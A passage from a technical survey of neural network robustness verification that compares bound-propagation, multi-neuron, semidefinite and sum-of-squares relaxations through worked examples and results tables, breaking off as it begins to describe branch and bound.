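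Guessing m* with an attack is often easier, but a proof that the margin never falls below the guess is itself a robustness proof. The backward pass is useful because it produces a linear function that provably never exceeds the margin.

### When a backward pass is exact

At any allowed input, the margin minus the linear bound equals the sum of the lines' errors there, each multiplied by the absolute value of its neuron's coefficient. No term in this sum is negative.

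The bound is therefore exact if some input minimises the linear function and every line with a nonzero coefficient meets its ReLU there. At that input the real margin equals L, so m* cannot be higher than L. The converse also holds. If L = m*, the linear bound equals the margin at x*, so every line with a nonzero coefficient must meet its ReLU there.

A chord meets the ReLU only at the two ends of its range. A lower line αz meets it at zero, and also at all positive inputs if α = 1 or at all negative inputs if α = 0. In the two-neuron example at ε = 1, both neurons use chords, so CROWN's bound can be exact only if an allowed input puts each neuron at −2 or 2. No allowed input does, so the bound cannot be exact. In the earlier example with 100 separate coordinates, the worst input puts every neuron at the top of its range, and the bound is exact despite 100 unstable neurons.

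If no neuron is unstable, the sum is empty and the backward pass is exact. This can happen at small radii. Suppose the original input in the two-neuron example is (0.5, 0) instead of (0, 0). Both neurons then have input 0.5, which can change by up to 2ε in either direction, so both stay active for ε up to 0.25.

| Radius ε | True margin | CROWN bound | IBP bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
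| 0.25 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

When the radius ε is above 0.25, CROWN's lower bound is ε − 0.25 below the true margin. IBP's lower bound is below the true margin at every positive radius, because IBP does not account for the inputs the two neurons share, even when both neurons are stable.

In deeper networks, too, each neuron's pre-activation bounds converge to a single value as the radius shrinks. Every neuron is therefore stable at a small enough radius, unless some neuron's pre-activation is exactly zero at the original image. That radius may be much smaller than the radius of interest.

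### Monotone and mixed-monotone networks

A function is monotone if raising an input never lowers its output. A ReLU network without negative weights is monotone, so each of its outputs is lowest over a box at the corner where every input is lowest. IBP therefore bounds each output exactly. But the margin between two outputs need not be monotone.

Suppose a classifier has one input x in [0, 2] and logits x for the true class and 2·ReLU(x − 1) for the other. Both logits are monotone, but their difference is 1 − |x − 1|, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Subtracting the highest value of the second logit from the lowest value of the first gives a lower bound of −2, although the true margin is 0.

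Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification without Set Propagation*, use this function to illustrate a design in which the network computes Φ₊ − Φ₋, the difference of two monotone subnetworks. The lower bound is Φ₊ at the lower corner of the box minus Φ₋ at the upper corner, and the upper bound swaps the corners. Computing both bounds takes two ordinary runs of the network.

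The lower bound depends on the choice of subnetworks. Writing the function as min(x, 1) − ReLU(x − 1) raises the bound from −2 to −1, and no other choice can do better. The function falls by 1 between x = 1 and x = 2, so the subtracted part must rise by at least 1, which puts the lower bound at −1 or below. But CROWN is exact on the original form. Its chord for ReLU(x − 1) is x/2, so its bound is x − 2·(x/2) = 0.

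Fingerhut and colleagues prove more generally that the distance between the upper and lower bounds is at least the function's total variation. Total variation is the largest total of rises and falls along any path on which no input decreases. Here it is 2, while the true range has width 1. For a function of one input, the total variation equals the width of the range only if the function is monotone over the interval.

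The networks are trained with a penalty on the distance between the bounds. The table shows the effect on a one-input test function and on a model of a system of tanks. Accuracy is R², the share of the variation in the target that the network explains. Tightness is the width of the computed range divided by the width found by sampling, so 1 is ideal.

| Weight of penalty | Test function, accuracy | Test function, tightness | Tanks, accuracy | Tanks, tightness |
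|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.985 | 1.82 | 1.000 | 1.88 |
| 0.01 | 0.986 | 1.02 | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.988 | 1.00 | 0.999 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.980 | 1.00 | 0.985 | 1.00 |
| 1.0 | 0.939 | 1.00 | 0.865 | 1.00 |

A small penalty removes nearly all the looseness in the bound with almost no loss of accuracy. Making the penalty large flattens the function and brings no further benefit. The method suits the tank system well because the system's true behaviour preserves the order of its starting states.

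The design itself also worsens the fit, lowering R² by at most about 0.01 compared with unconstrained networks. On the test function with four layers, R² fell from 0.9998 to 0.9895, which raised the unexplained variation about fiftyfold, from 0.02% to 1.05%.

On eight-layer networks for the test function, the new method's range was 5% wider than the sampled one, compared with 26% for CROWN and 0.2% for α-CROWN. The new method took 0.2 milliseconds, CROWN 54 and α-CROWN 4,330. IBP gives the same range as the new method but took about 11 times as long. With four layers, the new method's range was slightly looser than CROWN's. In a separate test with two layers, it was about six times too wide.

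All these experiments are regression tasks, and the formula would be less useful for a classifier with several logits. If each logit is a difference of monotone parts, grouping the monotone parts of the margin z_y - z_j gives exactly the lower bound on z_y minus the upper bound on z_j. As the first example of this kind showed, such a bound can be very loose even when both logits have exact ranges. A two-class network whose single output is the margin would avoid this problem.

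### Which functions allow exact bounds?

The lower bound can be exact for one network and loose for another that computes the same function. For example, |x| equals both ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) and −x + 2·ReLU(x). Suppose x ranges over [−1, 1] and the verifier bounds each ReLU below by the line of slope 0. The first network's lower bound is then 0, the true minimum, while the second's is −x, which falls to −1 at x = 1.

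Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, ask which functions have at least one network with exact bounds. Their standard is strict: the upper and lower bounds must both be exact on every box of inputs, not just on one. They consider continuous functions made of finitely many linear pieces, which are the functions that ReLU networks compute. For functions of one input, the results are as follows:

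| Relaxation | Monotone functions | Convex functions | All piecewise linear functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | Yes | No | No |
| CROWN's chord with a lower slope fixed at 0 or at 1 | Yes | Yes | Open |
| Triangle | Yes | Yes | Open |
| All neurons of a layer together | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The construction for IBP builds a monotone function from steps. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)) is 0 for negative x, rises to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. If x ranges over [−1, 2], the inner ReLU ranges over [0, 2], so the outer ReLU's input ranges over [−1, 1]. The outer ReLU cuts this to [0, 1], and subtracting that from 1 gives [0, 1], the exact range. Any increasing piecewise linear function is a constant plus a sum of such steps, scaled and shifted. All the steps are lowest at the left end of the interval and highest at the right end, so adding their ranges gives the exact range of the sum.

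IBP fails on |x| because the function falls and then rises. On [−1, 1], ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each reach 1, but at opposite ends. IBP adds the two maxima, so its upper bound is 2 instead of 1. An earlier theorem that Baader and colleagues cite shows that no other network for |x| makes IBP exact on every box.

The triangle relaxation is exact for convex piecewise-linear functions of one input when they are written as a linear term plus ReLUs with positive weights. For an upper bound, each ReLU's chord is exact at both ends of the interval, and a convex function reaches its maximum at one of them. For a lower bound, the triangle's lower sides are the ReLU itself. Each ReLU can be active to the left or right of its bend, as in the two versions of |x|, so a function with k bends has 2ᵏ such networks, and the triangle is exact on all of them. With the lower slope fixed at 0, the bound is exact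 for only one network of the corresponding form, the one in which every ReLU is active on the side of its bend away from the function's minimum.

With two inputs, the triangle relaxation can be loose even for a very simple function. The larger of two numbers, max(x, y), is convex and monotone, and a network can compute it as y + ReLU(x − y). When both inputs range over [0, 1], replacing the ReLU with its chord gives the upper bound (x + y + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 at (1, 1), while the true maximum is 1. If the margin is 1.2 − max(x, y), the true margin is 0.2 but the lower bound is −0.3.

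Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network for max(x, y) avoids the problem. A finite network switches its neurons along finitely many lines, so some point on the diagonal x = y has a small square around it in which neurons switch only along the diagonal, if at all. Inside this square, they replace the network layer by layer with a simpler one whose triangle bounds are at least as tight. The process ends with a single ReLU:

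b + w₁x + w₂y + αReLU(x − y)

The network computes max(x, y) as y + ReLU(x − y), and its linear lower bound is not exact on the square. The gap between the bound and the true margin is half the side of the square.

The proof of this theorem guarantees a failure only on some square, which may be tiny. The function is also trivial to bound by other means, since a monotone function reaches its maximum over a box at the upper corner. Near-exact bounds also remain possible. Baader and colleagues recall an earlier result that, for any continuous function on a bounded region and any permitted error, some ReLU network approximates the function so that even its IBP bounds are within that error on every box. That result does not provide a way to train such a network.

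### A barrier for joint relaxations

Relaxing the neurons of a layer together can give tighter bounds than relaxing each neuron separately with a triangle. The strongest form uses the smallest convex region containing every input-output pair the layer can produce, given the set of values that may enter it. This is exact for one hidden layer, but Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, prove that it can be inexact for deeper networks.

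A network with one input is enough for the proof. Let x range over [−1, 1], and let the first layer output u₁ = x + 1 and u₂ = ReLU(x). The margin is

m = 2|u₁ − 1| + 2|u₂ − ½|

which a second layer of ReLUs can compute. As x rises from −1 to 1, the pair (u₁, u₂) moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then turns towards (2, 1). The margin is never below 1 on this bent path.

Any convex region that contains the path also contains the point (1, ½), halfway between the path's ends, where the formula gives 0. No input produces this point, but a relaxation that treats each layer separately cannot remove it, because the second layer's constraints must allow every point in the region they start from. The certified bound is therefore at most 0, although the true margin is 1. Increasing the output weights can make this gap arbitrarily large.

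A relaxation that spans several layers could exclude the false point. To prevent this, Mao and colleagues insert layers that pass u₁ and u₂ on unchanged between the two parts of the network. With enough of these layers, no block the relaxation considers contains both the bend and the formula that depends on it. This works for blocks that span any fixed share of the network's depth below 100%. Relaxing the entire network as one block is exact by definition, but computing that relaxation requires solving the original problem. The result also holds for sigmoid and tanh, and Mao and colleagues formalised all their proofs in the proof language Lean.

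One way past the barrier is to split the inputs into cases. In the example, splitting at x = 0 leaves a straight path on each side, and both bounds become exact.

The other way is to rewrite the network without changing what it computes. If the true minimum is 1, replacing the output m with 1 + ReLU(m − 1) changes nothing at real inputs, but it keeps the relaxed output from falling below 1. A similar change using the true maximum makes the upper bound exact. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a practical method, since the rewriting uses the minimum that the verifier has to compute. The constant function has the same problem.

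They conclude that every piecewise linear function has a network that a joint relaxation can bound exactly, and contrast this with the triangle's failure on max(x, y). But their rewriting works for one fixed set of inputs, while Baader and colleagues require exact bounds on every box. On one fixed set, the same rewriting makes even IBP exact, because ReLU(m − 1) cuts off any value of m below 1. Their theorem alone therefore does not show an advantage for joint relaxations.

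Mao and colleagues show that a joint relaxation can bound max(x, y) exactly when x and y lie between 0 and 1. Their network computes the maximum as y + ReLU(x − y). The triangle relaxation uses only the fact that x − y lies between −1 and 1, while a joint relaxation can also use the value of y. Since x is at most 1, x − y is at most 1 − y, and so is ReLU(x − y). Adding y gives an upper bound of 1, which is exact, and the derivation doesn't require knowing the answer in advance. Because the network has one hidden layer, the joint relaxation is exact on every box. No network that computes max(x, y) achieves this with the triangle relaxation. Mao and colleagues extend the result to any number of inputs between 0 and 1 by taking the maximum of two values at a time.

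### Exactness from quadratic constraints

Another group of relaxations describes the ReLU with quadratic constraints. The equation h = ReLU(z) holds exactly when h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h(h − z) = 0. A semidefinite relaxation replaces each product of two variables with a new variable, arranges these new variables in a matrix, and requires the matrix to have no negative eigenvalues, as a matrix of actual products would. If an optimal matrix has rank one, its entries are actual products and the bound is exact.

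*SDP-CROWN* proves exactness when the ReLUs act directly on an input within an ℓ2 ball of radius ρ around zero. For output weights c and any chosen slopes g, the best linear lower bound is

c·ReLU(x) ≥ g·x − ρ‖min(c − g, g, 0)‖₂

where the minimum is taken entry by entry. To see why, consider the difference c·ReLU(x) − g·x. Coordinate i contributes (cᵢ − gᵢ)|xᵢ| if xᵢ is positive and gᵢ|xᵢ| if it is negative. Choosing the lower option for each coordinate, or setting xᵢ to zero if both are positive, leaves a linear function of the sizes |xᵢ|. The dual-norm formula then gives its minimum over the ball. The argument depends on the ball being centred at zero and on there being no weight matrix before the ReLUs.

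*Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* (Azuma, Kim and Yamashita, 2025) studies DeepSDP, a semidefinite verifier, on networks with one hidden layer. It proves that DeepSDP is exact for a single neuron if the ReLU is active at the midpoint of the neuron's input range. Some condition of this kind is necessary. If the input ranges from −5 to 1, the largest output is 1, which the ordinary chord gives exactly, but DeepSDP gives 1.125.

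The result extends to a box of inputs with a diagonal weight matrix, where each neuron depends on a different input. The problem then separates into one-neuron problems, which IBP also solves exactly.

The relaxation is not always exact when the input set is a ball, although the paper also claims exactness for any weight matrix in this case. One counterexample is the sum of the six ReLUs of w·x and −w·x, where w ranges over three unit vectors in the plane at angles of 0°, 60° and 120°. On the unit disc this sum is at most 2. The relaxation lets the two input coordinates behave like perpendicular vectors of length 1/√2, so each ReLU can contribute 1/(2√2), for a total of 3/√2, or about 2.12. The proof fails because it holds certain coefficients fixed while changing the variables they depend on.

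Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2026), in *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification*, turn to sum-of-squares (SOS) relaxations. These prove that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares plus suitable multiples of the constraints. Allowing higher degrees gives tighter bounds but makes the problem much larger. The paper proves that degree 4 is enough for an exact bound over a box if the network has one hidden layer and its unstable neurons meet three conditions:

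- Each unstable neuron shares inputs with at most one other unstable neuron.
- The shared inputs affect both neurons through the same weighted sum, apart from a scale factor.
- Whatever the values of the shared inputs, each neuron's private inputs can still switch it on or off.

For example, ReLU(x₁ + 0.5x₃) and ReLU(x₂ − 0.5x₃) meet these conditions when all three inputs range over [−1, 1]. Their sum is at most 2. The two chords give an upper bound of 2.5, while the sum-of-squares relaxation gives exactly 2. The proof treats each pair of neurons separately because different pairs share no inputs. It shows that the smallest convex region for a pair is determined by the cases where the shared sum is at its lowest and highest values.

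These conditions exclude even the two-neuron example used throughout, because x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ share both inputs, so neither has a private one. They also exclude ordinary fully connected layers with more than two unstable neurons, because all the neurons in such a layer depend on the same pixels.

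## What is gained by bounding neurons together?

In the two-neuron example, no choice of lines raises the certified lower bound above −0.5, although the true margin is 0.5. The chords allow both ReLU outputs to be too high at the same input. A verifier can recover the exact margin either by bounding each ReLU as a function of both inputs or by adding a constraint that links the two outputs.

### Two repairs for the two-neuron example

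Write h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs in [−1, 1], so that the margin is 2.5 − h₁ − h₂. The chord for h₁ is 1 + (x₁ + x₂)/2, which equals 1 at the corner (1, −1), where h₁ is 0. A linear upper bound on h₁ that depends only on z₁ = x₁ + x₂ cannot be lower at z₁ = 0, because it must be at least 2 at z₁ = 2 and at least 0 at z₁ = −2.

A bound that uses x₁ and x₂ separately has more freedom. Since x₂ is at most 1, x₁ + x₂ is at most 1 + x₁, which is never negative, so h₁ ≤ 1 + x₁. Swapping the inputs gives h₁ ≤ 1 + x₂, and the same argument works for h₂:

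h₁ ≤ min(1 + x₁, 1 + x₂)

h₂ ≤ min(1 + x₁, 1 − x₂)

The chord for h₁ is the average of 1 + x₁ and 1 + x₂, so it is never below the smaller of them. Adding h₁ ≤ 1 + x₂ and h₂ ≤ 1 − x₂ gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2, so the margin is at least 0.5. But the verifier has to pick the right pair of bounds. Using 1 + x₁ for both neurons gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2 + 2x₁, which can reach 4 and lowers the margin bound to −1.5.

The other repair keeps the triangles and adds the constraint h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2. The verifier can prove this constraint by checking the four on and off patterns, as in the calculation of the true margin. It has to use z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁, because the separate ranges of z₁ and z₂ would allow h₁ + h₂ to reach 4.

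### Bounding one neuron over all its inputs

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) generalises the first repair. Its method still relaxes one neuron at a time, but it gets past the convex relaxation barrier by relaxing the ReLU together with the linear step before it.

Take a neuron with weights w and bias b whose inputs range over a box. Let x_i⁻ be the end of input i's range where w_i x_i is smallest, and x_i⁺ the end where it is largest. For a set I of inputs, let S(I) be the neuron's pre-activation when the inputs in I are at their x⁻ ends and all the others at their x⁺ ends. Then, for every set I and every input j with S(I) ≥ 0 and S(I ∪ {j}) < 0,

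ReLU(w·x + b) ≤ Σ_{i∈I} w_i(x_i − x_i⁻) + S(I)·(x_j − x_j⁻)/(x_j⁺ − x_j⁻)

The left side is convex and the right side is linear, so checking the inequality at the corners of the box is enough. For h₁, S({1}) and S({2}) are 0 and S({1, 2}) is −2. The qualifying choices are I = {1} with j = 2 and I = {2} with j = 1, which give 1 + x₁ and 1 + x₂. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues prove that these inequalities, together with the ReLU's own two lower sides, describe the smallest convex region around the neuron's graph over the box, so no convex relaxation of a single neuron can be tighter when the box is the only constraint on its inputs.

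The number of inequalities for a neuron with d inputs of nonzero weight is at least d and at most ⌈d/2⌉ times the binomial coefficient "d choose ⌈d/2⌉". This maximum is 2 for two inputs, 1,260 for ten and about 5 × 10³⁰ for a hundred.

A verifier doesn't have to list all the bounds, because it can quickly find the lowest one at a given point x. It computes how far each input has moved from x_i⁻ towards x_i⁺, as a fraction of the range, and sorts the inputs by this fraction. Starting with the smallest, it adds inputs to I as long as S(I) stays at or above zero. The next input, which would make S negative, is j. At (1, −1), for example, the fraction is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, so the routine puts x₂ in I and returns 1 + x₂, which is exact there. Sorting n inputs takes on the order of n log n steps, and a refinement reduces this to n.

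Tjandraatmadja and colleagues built two verifiers on this routine. FastC2V first runs an ordinary backward pass with CROWN's lines. It then finds the input that minimizes the resulting linear bound, carries that input forward through the relaxed network, and replaces each neuron's chord if the routine finds a lower inequality at that point. Finally, it repeats the backward pass and keeps the better of the two bounds.

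In the example, the first pass gives 0.5 − x₁, which has its minimum of −0.5 all along the edge x₁ = 1. If the verifier picks the point (1, 0), the routine returns 1 + x₂ and 1 − x₂, and the next pass gives the exact 0.5. If it picks the corner (1, −1), the chord for h₂ is already exact there, so only the chord for h₁ changes, and the bound stays at −0.5 until a second round replaces the chord for h₂.

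OptC2V is slower but more thorough. For each bound, it solves the triangle relaxation as a linear program, adds the most violated inequality for each earlier neuron, and solves again, for a total of three solves.

The experiments used the first 1,000 test images of each dataset, excluding misclassified ones, and the table shows how many were certified. DeepPoly uses the same lines as CROWN, while "best lines" solves the triangle program for every neuron. kPoly is an earlier verifier that bounds small groups of neurons jointly.

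| Network and ℓ∞ radius | DeepPoly | FastC2V | Best lines | OptC2V | kPoly | Survive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6×100, 0.026 | 160 | 279 | 201 | 429 | 441 | 842 |
| MNIST, 9×100, 0.026 | 182 | 269 | 223 | 384 | 369 | 820 |
| MNIST, 6×200, 0.015 | 292 | 477 | 344 | 601 | 574 | 901 |
| MNIST, 9×200, 0.015 | 259 | 392 | 307 | 528 | 506 | 911 |
| MNIST, ConvSmall, 0.12 | 162 | 274 | 242 | 436 | 347 | 746 |
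| MNIST, ConvBig, 0.3 | 652 | 691 | 743 | 771 | 736 | 831 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvSmall, 2/255 | 359 | 390 | 373 | 398 | 399 | 482 |

FastC2V certified more images than the best lines on six of the seven networks and took less time on all seven. It averaged 5 to 57 seconds per image, compared with 23 seconds to 47 minutes for the triangle programs. One well-chosen inequality per neuron can therefore certify more images than an exact solution of the weaker relaxation. OptC2V certified the most images on five networks but took up to 58 minutes per image. Much of the gap still remains. On the 9×200 network, 383 images survived the attack but were not certified by OptC2V.

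The chord is still useful alongside the new inequalities, because they use only the range of each input to the neuron. A backward pass may already have found a narrower range for the neuron's pre-activation than those input ranges imply. In the earlier example with a second-layer neuron, v = 2.5 − h₁ − h₂, where h₁ and h₂ each range over [0, 2]. At h₁ = h₂ = 1.25, where v = 0, the best of the new inequalities allows an output of up to 0.94. The chord built on the backward pass's range for v, −0.5 to 2.5, allows only 0.42.

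De Palma, Behl and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms*, warn that leaving out the pre-activation bounds can make the relaxation looser than the triangles, and they include both the bounds and the triangles. Their two solvers work on the dual problem, where each inequality becomes a variable. Active Set starts with the triangle relaxation's variables and adds a few at a time, using a similar search for the most violated inequality, so its memory use grows with the number added. Saddle Point needs memory only in proportion to the size of the network, but its bound may be looser. Both run on graphics processors and give a valid bound at every step. De Palma and colleagues report better bounds than a standard linear programming solver in about a tenth of the time.

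### Constraints on several neurons

Even the best relaxation of each neuron separately can lose information about the neurons' joint outputs. Consider a margin of 1.5 minus the sum of four ReLUs, whose inputs are x₁ + x₂ − 1, x₁ − x₂ − 1, −x₁ + x₂ − 1 and −x₁ − x₂ − 1. Over the square [−1, 1]², each ReLU outputs 1 at one corner and 0 at the other three. The sum is convex, so it is largest at a corner, where it equals 1, and the smallest margin over the square is therefore 0.5.

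The centre of the square is halfway between each neuron's own corner and the opposite one, so any convex relaxation of a single neuron has to allow an output of ½ there. The four outputs can then add up to 2, which gives a margin bound of −0.5. Bounding the neurons in pairs removes the error. The outputs of the two neurons whose inputs contain +x₁ add up to at most (1 + x₁)/2, and those of the other two to at most (1 − x₁)/2. The total is therefore at most 1, which gives the exact margin.

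It is hard to decide which neurons to group, because a layer of 100 neurons contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) groups only two or three neurons at a time. Its method, PMNR, first runs DeepPoly. If DeepPoly doesn't settle the query, PMNR scores every unstable neuron with a rule adapted from those that branch-and-bound verifiers use to choose which neuron to split. It then picks the layer with the highest total score and groups the two or three highest-scoring neurons there.

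PMNR builds constraints on sums and differences of these neurons' outputs. It keeps the slopes of the single-neuron lines and looks for a tighter constant. In the four-neuron example, the chord for each neuron has slope ¼, so h ≤ z/4 + ¾. Adding two chords gives a constant of 1.5, but 1 is enough for the pair with +x₁. To find such a constant, PMNR bounds the expression separately for every combination of on and off states and keeps the weakest bound. It then solves a set of linear programs with the new constraints to tighten the bounds throughout the network. It can run this cycle up to ten times.

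With d neurons there are 3ᵈ − 2d − 1 ways to choose the signs, which is 4 for a pair, 20 for a triple and 72 for four neurons. Shmuel and Katz bound at most three neurons together because of this growth.

They tested PMNR inside Marabou, a complete verifier that alternates bound tightening with case splitting. They compared three versions that differed only in their initial bounds. One used DeepPoly alone, one used PMNR, and one built joint constraints for groups of neurons throughout the network. For each query, the verifier checked whether every output stayed within a fixed distance of its original value under ℓ∞ changes, which is slightly different from checking whether the margin stays positive. The time limit was 235 minutes. The table shows how many queries each version proved or disproved. LeakyReLU is a variant of ReLU that shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero.

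| MNIST network | Queries | DeepPoly | PMNR | Groups throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeakyReLU, 5 layers of 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 40 |
| LeakyReLU, 8 layers of 100 | 100 | 33 | 98 | 0 |
| LeakyReLU, 14 layers of 28 | 36 | 26 | 29 | 0 |
| ReLU, sign and max | 36 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| ReLU, multiplication and softmax | 36 | 10 | 29 | 36 |
| LeakyReLU and sigmoid | 36 | 18 | 27 | 18 |
| Total | 344 | 202 | 301 | 94 |

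PMNR settled 99 more queries than DeepPoly, but 65 of them came from one network. On easy queries the extra constraints mostly wasted time. Constraining groups throughout the network usually took too long, but on the network with multiplication and softmax it settled all 36 queries, at an average of 108 minutes each. PMNR settled 29 of them, at an average of under a minute each. All six networks are small, with 280 to 800 hidden neurons. Shmuel and Katz leave comparisons with other multi-neuron verifiers to future work.

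Larger groups of neurons allow tighter bounds, but even a joint relaxation of every neuron in a layer can be inexact in a deeper network, as in the bent-path example.

### What a semidefinite relaxation captures

An ℓ2 perturbation set links all the coordinates. If one changes by the full radius, the others can't change at all. Separate ranges for each coordinate cannot express this link, and a constraint on two or three neurons captures only a little of it. A semidefinite relaxation can express it because it has variables for the products of neuron values. The sum of squares that defines the ball becomes a linear constraint on these variables, and the products of different neurons show how they vary together.

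Bounding neurons together this way is impractical for networks with more than about 10,000 neurons. A layer of 1,000 neurons has about 500,000 distinct pairwise products, and the solving time grows roughly with the cube of the number of neurons.

*SDP-CROWN* keeps only the ball. It adds one number λ per layer to the backward pass and still produces an ordinary linear bound. The paper derives the bound from the dual of a semidefinite relaxation, but a direct argument leads to the same formula. Suppose a layer's pre-activations z lie within ℓ2 distance ρ of a centre z̄, and the verifier needs a lower bound on c·ReLU(z) with slopes g. For any positive λ,

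c·ReLU(z) − g·z ≥ c·ReLU(z) − g·z − (λ/2)(ρ² − ‖z − z̄‖²)

because the subtracted term is never negative inside the ball. The right-hand side is a sum of separate quadratic expressions, one per neuron, and each has a simple minimum. Adding up the minima gives

c·ReLU(z) ≥ g·z − ½[λ(ρ² − ‖z̄‖²) + ‖φ‖²/λ]

where φ_i is the smallest of c_i − g_i − λz̄_i, g_i + λz̄_i and 0. Any positive λ gives a valid bound, so the verifier can improve λ by gradient ascent, just as α-CROWN improves its slopes.

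Suppose the inputs of the two-neuron example range over the disc of radius 1 instead of the square. The true margin is again 0.5. Each pre-activation ranges from −√2 to √2, so each chord is z/2 + 0.71. The linear lower bound is then 1.09 − x₁, and its minimum is 0.09. The pair (z₁, z₂) fills a disc of radius √2 around zero. With the same slopes and λ = ½, the formula lowers the chords' total constant from 1.41 to 1. The bound becomes 1.5 − x₁, and its minimum is 0.5, the true margin. CROWN can certify up to a radius of 1.04, and SDP-CROWN up to the true limit of 1.25.

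The worked example in the *SDP-CROWN* paper is less convincing. Its network computes −|x₁ − x₂| on a disc of radius 1 around (1, 1), and SDP-CROWN improves the lower bound from −2 to the exact −√2. But the −2 comes from using IBP for the pre-activation bounds. With exact pre-activation ranges from the dual-norm formula, the ordinary chords also give −√2.

For deeper layers, SDP-CROWN needs a ball around each layer's pre-activations. It computes the ball's radius by multiplying the previous radius by the weight matrix's spectral norm, the most that the matrix can stretch any vector. ReLU never moves two points further apart, so the radius remains valid after it. This works well only if the spectral norms are small, and the paper's networks were all trained to keep them small. The table gives percentages of 200 test images and average times per image. "Lipschitz" takes the original margin and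 subtracts the radius times the product of the layers' norms. A dash means that the method took too long.

| Network and ℓ2 radius | Survive attack | α-CROWN | Best lines | Lipschitz | SDP-CROWN | Full semidefinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, MLP, 1.0 | 54 | 1.5 (1.2 s) | 9 (75 s) | 29 | 32.5 (2.5 s) | 53 (0.3 h) |
| MNIST, ConvSmall, 0.3 | 84.5 | 0 (17 s) | 10 (0.6 h) | 77.5 | 81.5 (12 s) | – |
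| CIFAR-10, CNN-C, 24/255 | 47 | 24.5 (5.8 s) | 24.5 (0.3 h) | 36.5 | 42.5 (10 s) | – |
| CIFAR-10, ConvLarge, 8/255 | 72.5 | 2.5 (47 s) | – | 47.5 | 63.5 (73 s) | – |

The Lipschitz method, which takes about a second or less for a whole network, beats α-CROWN in every row and the best lines wherever their computation finished. On these networks, the shape of the ball matters more than the choice of lines. The first row shows how much a full semidefinite relaxation can add. It fails to certify only 1% of the images, not counting those that the network misclassifies or the attack succeeds on. SDP-CROWN gives up most of that advantage to save time, but it can handle the last network, which has about 65,000 neurons.

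### Keeping the orientation of the set

A weight matrix usually turns a ball into a tilted ellipsoid. For example, if x ranges over the disc of radius 1, the points z = (x₁ + x₂, x₁) fill a tilted ellipse of area 3.1. The spectral norm gives an enclosing disc of area 8.2. SDP-CROWN can also use ellipsoids with axes parallel to the coordinate axes, but here its rule only reduces the area to 7.6. The narrower the true set is in some tilted direction, the looser these enclosures become.

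The affine-image version of SDP-CROWN by Chiu and colleagues describes the set as the weight matrix W applied to the previous layer's ellipsoid, which preserves the tilt. It also gives each neuron its own multiplier λ_i. The constant in the linear bound includes −σ/2, where σ must be at least every eigenvalue of the matrix M = Wᵀdiag(λ)W (for an input ball of radius 1). A smaller σ gives a tighter bound, but enforcing the exact eigenvalue condition would bring back the semidefinite problem, which takes a lot of computation to solve.

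The older version in effect sets σ to the squared spectral norm of W times the largest λ_i. The new one uses a test on the rows of M. For any positive weights l, no eigenvalue exceeds the largest value, over all rows i, of

M_ii + Σ_{j≠i} (l_j/l_i)|M_ij|

For the tilted ellipse above, the two methods compare as follows:

| Multipliers (λ₁, λ₂) | Largest eigenvalue | Older rule | Row test, equal weights | Row test, best weights |
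|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2.62 | 2.62 | 3 | 2.62 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 2.62 | 1 | 1 |

The older rule loses nothing when all the multipliers are equal, but it cannot benefit from unequal ones. The row test can, but only if the verifier also optimises the weights l. In larger matrices with entries of both signs, even the best weights may leave some slack.

The row test takes the least computation in convolutional layers, where each neuron depends on a small patch of the image. Two inputs have a nonzero entry in M only if some patch contains both. With patches of 4 by 4 pixels, each input can have nonzero entries only with inputs in a 7 by 7 neighbourhood, and the program computes only those entries.

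The new version also optimises the slopes g freely, together with λ, l and the other multipliers that set the constant, instead of taking the slopes from α-CROWN. Freer slopes and a better enclosing set each raise the average margin bound on networks without Lipschitz regularisation. When Chiu and colleagues removed the changes one at a time, they found a further gain from optimising l instead of fixing it at 1.

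On the networks trained for small Lipschitz constants, both versions use the simple ball, so the new version's modest gains in verified accuracy cannot come from preserving the tilt. The product of the layers' norms is between 0.8 and 5.1 for these networks and between 325 and 1,132 for the others. The networks with small constants can be less accurate on unaltered images, though. Of two MNIST networks with the same architecture, the regularised one classifies 87.5% of these images correctly and the other 98.5%.

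The running times also differed between regularised and unregularised networks. The new version was faster than the old on eight of the nine regularised networks, taking 1.8 to 7.7 seconds per image. On the three CIFAR-10 networks without regularisation, it took 21 to 25 seconds, about three times as long as the old version. These experiments used the tilted set only in the first layer. The theory also covers later layers and other distances, including ℓ∞, but the method so far works only for ReLU networks.

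## Can splitting into cases close the gap?

Every relaxation so far has had to hold over the whole perturbation set. Branch and bound instead divides the set into cases, according to whether chosen neurons are on or off, and bounds each case separately. Given enough time, this closes the gap for a ReLU network, because the network is linear once every neuron is fixed on or off. But each neuron we split on can double the number of cases.

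The search works as follows:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole set, and stop if it is positive.
2. Otherwise, pick an unstable neuron and form two cases, one where its input z is at least 0 and one where z is at most 0. The neuron is stable in both cases, so it needs no relaxation.
3. Compute a lower bound for each case, and set aside the cases with positive bounds.
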